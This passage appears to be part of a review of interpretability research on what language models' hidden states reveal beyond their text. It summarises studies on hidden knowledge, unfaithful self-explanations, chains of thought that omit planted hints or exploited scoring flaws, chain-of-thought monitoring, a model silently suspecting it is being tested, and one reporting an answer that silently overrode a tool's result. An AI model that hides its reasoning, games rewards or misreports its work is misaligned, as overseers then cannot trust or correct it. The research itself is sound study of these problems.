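The researchers also followed the "Yes" and "No" logits through the model with a tuned lens, which estimates the final logits from each layer's hidden state. The lens gives two numbers per layer, so they compared it with an equal number of final logits. The final logits were better for colour (0.85 against 0.62), while the lens was slightly better for counting the other objects (an error of 1.13 against 1.27). Someone with enough of the final logits may therefore learn little more about the target by using the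 lens on earlier layers.

### Correct answers that a model almost never writes

The details in those images were in the input, but a language model may also hold facts from its training that it fails to state. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on roughly 1,700 questions about who someone had married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which record label represented a musician. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it wasn't among them.

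They measured knowledge by ranking. For each question they took every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and calculated

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The score can come from the model's outputs or from a probe on its hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if a score from its hidden states gives a higher average $K$ than any score based on its output probabilities.

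One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
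| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probability of writing each answer ranks three pairs correctly, the probability of judging it correct ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. The probe still gives "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half. Perfect knowledge in this sense means only that every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, so the probe could still reject all six answers if used to label each one true or false.

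The probe did better than the output scores for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, as when the probe ranks 70 per cent of pairs correctly and the best output score ranks 50 per cent. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. The best output score always came from asking the model to check an answer, so these models could often recognise a correct answer that they were unlikely to write.

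In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples. These cases cannot be explained by a probe that favours whatever the model is likely to write, because answers that the model almost never writes would then rank near the bottom. Such a probe could still have done well in training, because Gekhman and colleagues used other questions for which the model's preferred answer was correct, and paired that answer with an incorrect one.

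The hidden knowledge was hard to use. Choosing among the 1,000 samples with the probe raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 per cent if the samples had always included the correct answer.

### A model that answers YES to everything

Since $K$ depends only on ranking, it doesn't show whether a model would turn a good ranking into good answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a model that ranks well but answers at chance. The researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The researchers made each of the others by changing one thing in a valid conclusion, usually adding or removing a "not".

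The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50 per cent and its answers carried no information. A probe on its hidden states separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964. The AUC is the fraction of pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion in which the valid one scores higher, so 0.5 is chance. It resembles $K$, but compares conclusions across the whole test instead of answers to one question. The conclusions came from 30 patterns of argument, and the researchers always tested the probe on a pattern that was not in its training data.

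They then looked at the margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. Even without a probe, the margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. Valid conclusions usually had higher margins, but every margin was above zero, so the model always answered YES. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If margins followed a bell curve, only about two in a million would produce a NO.

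Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold of about 2.93 on 29 of the patterns and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each pattern. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, and it requires no labelled examples if half of the items are known to be valid.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, its AUC hardly changed, and accuracy rose to about 81 per cent. The examples seem to have shifted the scores without making the model much better at logic. Letting the model write out its reasoning first raised accuracy to 90 per cent, probably because the extra tokens let it compute more.

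Larger models from the same family had much less trouble with the threshold:

| | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In the model with 8 billion weights, the probe added only 0.008 to the margin's AUC (the table's figures differ by 0.009 because of rounding). This model's written answers were worse than the 4-billion model's because in 113 cases it wrote neither YES nor NO, and Villuri and colleagues counted those as wrong. Reading the margin directly avoids this problem.

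They also varied the question wording, answer labels and option order in five models. Across 90 combinations, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the margin's AUC changed much less. A tester who saw only the answers could easily mistake a bad threshold for a lack of ability.

### Miscalibrated, concealed and undetected

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases in which the written answers are useless. On a test with two valid and two invalid items, the model might answer YES to all four because every margin is above zero.

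| Case | Margins, valid items | Margins, invalid items | Probe scores, valid items | Probe scores, invalid items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | 5 and 4 | 3 and 2 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Concealed | 5 and 3 | 5 and 3 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Undetected | 5 and 3 | 5 and 3 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

In the miscalibrated case, moving the threshold from 0 to 3.5 makes every answer correct. No threshold helps in the concealed case, because each valid item has the same margin as an invalid one. The probe still separates valid from invalid items, so the hidden states contain the information, but the readout to YES and NO doesn't capture it. In the undetected case, the probe fails too. The model may not have computed the answer, or it may represent the answer in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

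The smallest model was mainly miscalibrated, but the probe did somewhat better than the margin, so a little information was also concealed. To get an undetected case, Villuri and colleagues had the model follow an ant's moves around a grid and judge whether a given final position was correct. The wrong positions were correct endpoints for other ants, so the position alone gave no clue. After four to six moves, the AUC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe. After two or three moves, it was 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the probe, which suggests that the model had done part of the calculation and the readout had missed some of it.

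Another kind of failure falls outside this scheme. When the prompt told the 4-billion-parameter model to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the AUC fell as low as 0.03, which means the model ranked almost every pair backwards. Swapping the two labels would fix this, but moving the threshold can't.

### What someone who sees only the text can miss

For the miscalibrated model, someone with the logits can learn almost as much as someone with the hidden states, while a reader of the answers learns nothing. That is partly because Villuri and colleagues always took the highest-scoring answer. At a margin of $m$, a model that samples between the two answers would write NO with probability

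$$P(\text{NO}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

At the fitted threshold of 2.93, this is about 5 per cent. An item with a margin of 2.3 would produce about 18 NOs in 200 repetitions, and one with a margin of 3.6 would produce about 5. A user who could repeat each question a few hundred times could therefore rank many of the items from text alone. This resembles testing several copies of Moore's machine. The limit therefore depends on both how often the observer may ask and what each answer contains.

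Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that someone who sees only text can't reliably distinguish honest answers from plausible inventions, and they offer two theorems in support.

The first theorem concerns a model asked about the conclusions of a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto. If the study exists, the model should report its conclusions, and if it doesn't, the model should decline to answer. If honesty means doing the right thing at least 90 per cent of the time in either case, the model must answer with a probability of at least 0.9 and decline with a probability of at least 0.9, which is impossible.

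The proof is correct, but it concerns the information available to the model, not to the observer. If the model's behaviour depends only on the question, its logits are also the same in both worlds, so showing them to the observer wouldn't help. The theorem also assumes the same model in both worlds, but in a world where the study exists, the model might have been trained on it.

The second theorem adds a supervisor who rewards answers but can't feasibly check this one. The supervisor gives an invented answer the same reward in both worlds, so Mason and Anand conclude that training can't teach the model to treat the two worlds differently. That would follow if the model could learn about such questions only from rewards for this answer. But it might learn from questions that are easy to check to decline when it doesn't recognise a name, and then do the same for Dr Yamamoto.

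Their experiment is better evidence, though for a weaker claim. They asked four models 200 questions, half with answers and half without, the latter about things like invented people and diseases. The entropy of the models' token probabilities separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.757. No feature of the text exceeded 0.70, and the models' stated confidence was worse than chance.

Without checking, 75.8 per cent of the responses were acceptable. Checking 30 per cent of them raised this to 87.6 per cent when the responses to check were chosen by length, and to 90.2 per cent when they were chosen by entropy. Length, which can be measured from the text alone, therefore provided about four-fifths of the improvement that entropy did. Entropy failed on citations because the models produced invented ones with more confidence than real ones.

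Largely the same questions led to high entropy across the models, with a rank correlation of 0.762. Mason and Anand take this as a sign that the signal generalises. It also suggests that much of the signal comes from the question. If so, an observer without access to one model's logits could learn something similar by running a different, open model on the same question. However, the correlation was only 0.36 in a more varied group of models, so this might not work well in general.

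### What a probe's success can mean

A probe can find a fact that the model doesn't use. Qwen's hidden states indicate a sphere's material even when the question is only about its colour, though the material shouldn't affect the answer. Villuri and colleagues did not alter the hidden states to test whether the model used what their probes found, and they describe their probes as correlational.

A probe may also do the task itself. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that a hidden state almost always determines the whole prompt, at least if the numbers are exact. A powerful enough classifier could therefore reconstruct the premises, work out whether the conclusion follows and succeed even if the model had done no logic. This is a reason to use simple probes that can only add up weighted numbers. As a further check, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 training the same kind of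 probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those too, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

Villuri and colleagues' results are some evidence against the possibility that their probe was doing the logic from the words alone. If it had been, it should have done better on the model's early layers. Its AUC was at most 0.60 up to layer 4, but reached 0.95 by layer 16. The probe also failed on the longer ant problems, despite having 1,600 examples.

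They were less successful in confirming that the probe had detected logical validity. When they removed the premises, leaving the model no way to determine whether the conclusion followed, a probe still had an AUC of 0.82. Many of the invalid conclusions probably sounded odd, especially those with an added "not". The premises mattered most when the researchers had swapped the roles of two things in a sentence but kept the same words. In those cases, the AUC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. The overall AUC of 0.96 therefore reflects both logical validity and plausibility.

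When a model writes a longer answer, visible features of the text can predict whether it is correct as well as a probe can. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and trained probes to predict which were correct. They compared the probes with a simple classifier that used only ten features of the written answer, such as its length and whether it was complete. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. Most of the wrong answers were fragments or half-finished conclusions, so a careful reader could have spotted them.

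The way researchers mark answers can also create a false result. In an earlier version of this test, an answer counted as correct if it contained enough of the right keywords. The probe did well, but it could have done so by detecting length, because longer answers tend to contain more keywords. When two other language models marked the answers more strictly, the proportion counted as correct fell from 15.7 to 5.5 per cent, and the probe did worse than the simple classifier.

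### When a model knows more than it says

A claim that a model has knowledge its outputs don't reveal needs to specify whether "outputs" means its answers or its logits. The smallest model in Villuri and colleagues' test held much more information than its answers revealed, but only slightly more than its logits revealed. They conclude that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the logits. The evidence supports this well for their own task, but the task was artificial and their largest model had 8 billion weights.

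A bad threshold can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' results, because $K$ depends only on the ranking of the scores, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The gap they found must come from a readout that misses some of the information, or from a poor choice of question. They asked the models to judge an answer by replying "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect, and Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters could badly distort the margin. Repeating the experiment with "yes" and "no" would show how much of the gap depends on the letters.

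Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seemed accessible only from inside the model. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may be able to name the club Oasis first played at, but not the band that played its first gig at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent when they had to answer immediately.

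Part of this difference comes from the definitions. A model counted as having stored a fact if it succeeded on either of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it answered all four questions correctly. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each task and question, it would appear to have stored 99 per cent of the facts and to know only 66 per cent. But the definitions don't explain why the models did especially badly on reversed questions while still recognising the answers in multiple-choice tests. When the models reasoned before answering, they also recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly. An outsider may therefore be able to learn much of what a single answer misses by asking in other ways.

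This approach may fail if a model withholds an answer because of its instructions or training. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapted a police technique that looks for a suspect's reaction to the true detail of a crime among false ones. It used a probe to identify which candidate answer the model recognised as correct. The probe's accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87 across eight models, where chance was 0.25. It still worked when models hid what they knew, including some models that other people had trained to hide it. When training had removed the knowledge, the probe did no better than on questions the model had never been able to answer.

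That last result is good evidence that the probe was detecting the model's knowledge and not working out the answers itself. However, an answer the model withholds isn't necessarily concealed in Villuri and colleagues' sense. A model may write a wrong answer while its logits still rank the right one above the other wrong ones, and an observer who can see the logits could then find the right answer without a probe.

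## Experiments that compare a model's account of itself with its computation

A model's answer can leave out much of what its hidden states contain. Researchers can ask the model to describe its own processing, but the description is informative only if it depends on that processing. Someone who has forgotten why she chose a restaurant can still give a sensible reason for choosing it. To test a language model's description, researchers can compare it with the computation, or change the computation and see whether the model reports the change.

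### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to calculate that the sum ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

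The researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the tracing showed that the model had used a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to calculate them without such guidance.

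Someone who read only the conversation would have no reason to doubt the explanation, because both methods give the right answer. Even a wrong answer might not show which method the model used, since either a low estimate or forgetting to carry the 1 could turn 95 into 85. While the model writes its explanation, it can still read cached results from the positions where it worked out the sum, so the false account doesn't come from a lack of access to them. The model may never have learned to use them for this purpose.

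### How attribution graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues traced the sum with an attribution graph, which shows how parts of a computation contribute to one another and to the output. The single numbers in a hidden state seldom have a clear meaning, so the researchers first trained a second network to imitate much of the model's internal computation using "features". Each feature tends to be active for something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 6. They then ran the prompt and calculated how much each active feature added to later features and to the logits. If feature $s$ has activity $a_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has weight $w_{st}$, the contribution is

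$$A_{st} = a_s w_{st}$$

For example, an activity of 3 multiplied by a weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the input of $t$. Since a full graph is too large to read, the researchers removed the weakest connections and grouped similar features by hand. They could then test a graph by suppressing a group of features in the original model and checking whether the output changed as expected from the graph.

The second network is an imperfect copy, and the graph includes its errors as separate nodes, which can influence the answer but which nobody can interpret. The method also treats the model's attention as fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from one position to another, but not why the model's attention moved it. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are mostly successes.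 The graph is therefore better evidence that the two routes exist than that the model uses only those routes when it adds.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

In the addition example, the model explained its answer after giving it. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, so it might be more reliable. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint. One hint said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Others put the answer in the question's metadata, or in a message supposedly obtained through unauthorised access to a computer system.

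The researchers inferred that a model had used a hint if adding the hint made it switch to the hinted answer. They corrected for answers that change by chance. Suppose that adding hints to 100 four-option questions changes 30 answers to the hinted option and a total of 10 to the two remaining options. Chance changes should reach each option about equally often, so about 5 of the 30 were probably accidental. If the chain of thought mentions using the hint in 10 of the 30 cases, the corrected rate at which the model reports using hints is 10 out of 25, or 40 per cent.

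On average, Claude mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers made Claude mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder set.

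The researchers also trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time. In five of the six settings, they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of their chains of thought.

These figures measure omissions, and a chain of thought that leaves out a hint may still describe other steps correctly. But the omission can also make the written steps misleading, as Lindsey and colleagues found in one case using an attribution graph. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to calculate a difficult cosine, multiply it by 5 and round down, and said he had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated the value. According to the graph, the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5.

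### Tasks that require written reasoning

A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that we should distinguish two uses of written reasoning. It can justify an answer that the model could have reached without it, or it can serve as working memory that the model needs, much as a person needs paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. When Emmons and colleagues made the hints hard enough to require several steps of calculation, the models wrote those steps out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with hints that the models couldn't use without written working, and found that the models almost always mentioned the hints.

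This reply fits the limit on opaque serial depth, which means that a standard model must pass its longer calculations through written tokens, and it doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues. Someone who monitors a model's chain of thought may learn a lot about a long plan, because the model has to write much of it down. They may still miss why the model preferred that plan, because a preference can act within a single step, as the professor's opinion did.

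### Injecting a thought and asking about it

In the hint experiments, researchers had to infer what influenced the model. They can instead add a representation of a concept to its hidden states and ask whether it notices. Lindsey did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). To represent a concept such as bread, he recorded a hidden state while the model prepared to talk about it, and subtracted the average hidden state for many other words. He then added the result to the model's hidden states in an unrelated conversation. In the prompt, he told the model that a researcher might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.

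The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used the layer and strength that worked best. Weaker injections often had no effect, and stronger ones could make the model's replies incoherent. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to have detected one. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, which is too low for false alarms alone to explain the detections.

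Other explanations are harder to exclude. The injection might disturb the model in a way that makes "yes" more likely, and the injected concept might then push the word "bread" into the reply, as it could into any other text. The injection would then have produced the reply directly, without the model detecting anything unusual. To make this explanation less likely, Lindsey looked for replies in which the model reported something unusual before it named the concept.

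Another of his experiments gives some evidence that the model's account of itself depends on its earlier internal states and not only on the visible text. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its hidden states at positions before the word, the model was more likely to say it had intended the word and to give a made-up reason for it.

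### The same question put to eight open models

A larger study, Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), found no such ability in smaller models. Ferrara altered the hidden states of eight models with up to 15 billion weights as they read ordinary test questions, then asked each model whether its computation had changed. He compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same question. He also used random disturbances to check whether a model noticed the particular change or just general disruption. Another copy of the model saw only the visible text, to show how much an outsider could guess.

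None of the eight could reliably tell altered runs from unaltered ones. Over 11,216 pairs, the AUC was about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Ferrara calculates that the true advantage over chance is less than 0.15 percentage points.

That bound is less informative than it looks. All of these pairs come from two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and the other six had fewer than 100 pairs each. Qwen supplied two-thirds of the pairs and almost always answered that nothing had changed. Constant answers give an AUC of exactly 0.5, with very little statistical uncertainty, whatever the model has registered internally. The estimate also leaves out pairs with unreadable replies. Counting those replies as showing no sign of detection moves the estimate by about thirty times its own size, to below chance.

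Qwen's stated confidence was a better indicator than its answers of whether Ferrara had altered its computation. Confidence was lower in altered runs, and in one comparison it separated them from unaltered runs with an AUC of 0.647. Someone who read only the answers would have missed this signal. Answers were similarly uninformative in Villuri and colleagues' logic test, where a small model always answered YES.

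The hidden states contained a much clearer signal. At the layer where the alteration took place, a simple probe detected it with 95.8 per cent accuracy in Qwen and 75 per cent in Mistral. At the later layers tested, it made no mistakes on 48 held-out examples from either model. The information was therefore available, but the untrained models may have had no mechanism for using it. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen to report one kind of alteration. The trained copy detected all 100 new alterations of that kind and raised no false alarms in 100 unaltered runs. Output bandwidth was therefore not what limited Qwen, since a yes or a no takes only one bit.

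Ferrara's study doesn't refute Lindsey's. Lindsey injected meaningful concepts into much larger models, while Ferrara's alterations had no nameable content, so he couldn't ask the models to identify what had changed. His random controls were also uneven. The random disturbance had nearly the same effect as the real alteration in Qwen, but about 40 per cent more in Mistral. In the other six models, he matched the disturbance to the alteration only in size. This unevenness would matter more if the models had succeeded.

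### The part of a hidden state that can become words

Models may be able to report some kinds of internal content but not others. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the kinds that Claude models can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to a hidden state at one layer would affect the final hidden state at the same position and later ones. They averaged these effects over positions and 1,000 texts:

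$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Applying the model's usual readout to $J_\ell h_{\ell,t}$ gives a list of words that this state tends to make the model write, now or later. A tuned lens mainly predicts the next token, while the Jacobian lens can also detect a concept that the model is using but isn't about to write.

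For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time.

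Gurnee and colleagues split a concept's representation into two parts to see how much of it can become words. One part was a combination of a few of the lens's word directions, and the other was the remainder. They swapped each part separately for the corresponding part of another concept.

| | Part made of word directions | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance, for a concept the model names | 6–7% | about 93% |
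| Swap puts the new concept among the top five answers | 59% | 5% |
| Share of variance, for an unspoken intermediate step | about 10–15% | about 85–90% |
| Swap changes the answer to a two-step question | 61% | 28% |

The remainder's figure fell from 28 to 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant word directions at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through those directions at later layers.

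Some of this follows from the method, since the lens selects directions that affect words. The two-step questions are better evidence, because the model used the intermediate concept without writing it. The percentages of variance measure how much of the variation in the numbers each part accounts for, not how much information it contains. One feature that varies widely can carry a single bit while several that vary slightly carry many, so the remainder doesn't necessarily contain 93 per cent of the information.

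### When a correct report says little about the process

A model can have the same information in one form that it can report and another that it can't. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet a passage broken into lines of similar width. When they asked it to continue the passage, it broke the new lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked for the width of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed that answer to 65 but didn't affect where the model broke lines when it continued the passage.

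The answer of 46 was accurate, but it came from a different representation than the one that controlled the line breaks. The question had caused the model to produce a number it could report. Correctly reporting a fact therefore doesn't show that the model has access to the process that normally uses that fact.

An experiment on language gave a similar result. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage, then replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a question about the passage. The model then called the passage French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

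The reportable part also has a limited capacity. In the middle layers, about 25 word directions were typically active at a time. When Sonnet read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read appeared in the lens at any point. Suppressing the ten strongest directions at each position greatly reduced accuracy on two-step questions but hardly affected simple classification. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its working, which supports Emmons and colleagues' view that written steps can substitute for internal memory.

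A list of words also doesn't show how the model got from one to the next. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5, but not how the model calculated each number, so the lens wouldn't have revealed the two routes in Haiku's addition. Gurnee and colleagues add that the lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, and that they can't make sense of some of its lists.

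The researchers also repeated a version of Lindsey's injection test. They wrote the start of the model's reply, which said that it had detected a thought. With nothing injected, the most likely thought for the model to name was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was reading the prompt. When they injected a word direction, the model named the injected concept in most trials. So even a report of a thought that nobody injected can reflect something in the hidden states. But the prewritten opening requires the model to name something, so this version tests naming more than detection.

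### Turning a hidden state into text and back

A natural language autoencoder describes a hidden state in full sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one made from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a hidden state and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. The first is rewarded for descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate, while the second is trained to reconstruct hidden states better from the descriptions.

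They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt version and $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so between a fifth and two-fifths of the variance was lost. Each description had fewer than 500 tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000, that is at most about 8,500 bits, compared with 65,536 bits of storage for a hidden state in the earlier example.

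The descriptions can help researchers find the cause of odd behaviour. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which didn't depend on the descriptions being true, then showed features for "ends in 91" outweighing features for the tool's result.

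The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They read 50 randomly chosen positions in each reply, and counted the reply if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. They found such signs in more than 5 per cent of replies on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model had never written that it might be in a test. They found signs in only 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. The rate rose and fell as expected when the researchers pushed the hidden states towards or away from a representation of being tested. The rate doesn't measure how strongly the model suspects a test, since reading more positions would tend to raise it.

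### Why a readable description can still be wrong

The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't require the description to be true. If the first copy wrote "cat" whenever the text was about greyhounds, the second could learn to rebuild the hidden state for greyhounds from "cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it probably didn't depend on peculiarities of wording. But a French translation would still refer to a cat, so these tests can't rule out claims that are consistently false.

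Many of the claims were false. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. For Opus 4.6, about 64 per cent of the claims about a text's theme were right, but only about a quarter of those about specific details were. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to identify which claims were false.

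Researchers can check such claims against the text. They usually can't check claims about what the model believed or intended, which is where they most need the method. The first copy is also a capable language model, so it may add a plausible inference of its own, much as a powerful probe may do a task that the model under study hasn't done.

A later experiment on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee plausible descriptions. Before the main training, both copies are trained on sample descriptions written by Claude, and for this experiment Claude was asked to make them false. The resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started from ordinary samples, yet under 1 per cent of its claims were plausible. The rate for the ordinary version was only about 8 per cent, far below that for Opus 4.6, so the problem may be less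 severe in larger models. The false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction.

Training did remove some false content. In another run, every sample description ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The sentence soon disappeared, probably because an unchanging sentence doesn't help identify which hidden state a description belongs to.

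### Building the report into the system

A designer can avoid relying on a model's self-description by building a connection between an internal state and the output. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, did this with small networks that had to pass through two numbered states before answering. For one input, the states were normally 4 then 5, and the answer was 5. When Belay changed the first state to 12, the second became 13, but the answer was still 5 because the last step keeps only the remainder after division by 8.

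A separate program recorded the first state and used it to make certain words slightly more likely in a short written report. For example, one state might make "therefore" more likely in a sentence where another would make "thus" more likely, without changing the meaning. A detector combined many such word choices to identify the state in both runs of all 128 matched pairs, for each of two network designs.

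The wording reveals the state only because the program reads the state directly, so anyone who relies on the wording has to trust that program. The designer also has to know in advance which state matters. Belay trained three more networks to produce only the answer, without prescribing any intermediate states. All three learned the task perfectly, but simple probes of the one network tested found no intermediate state that a signal could report.
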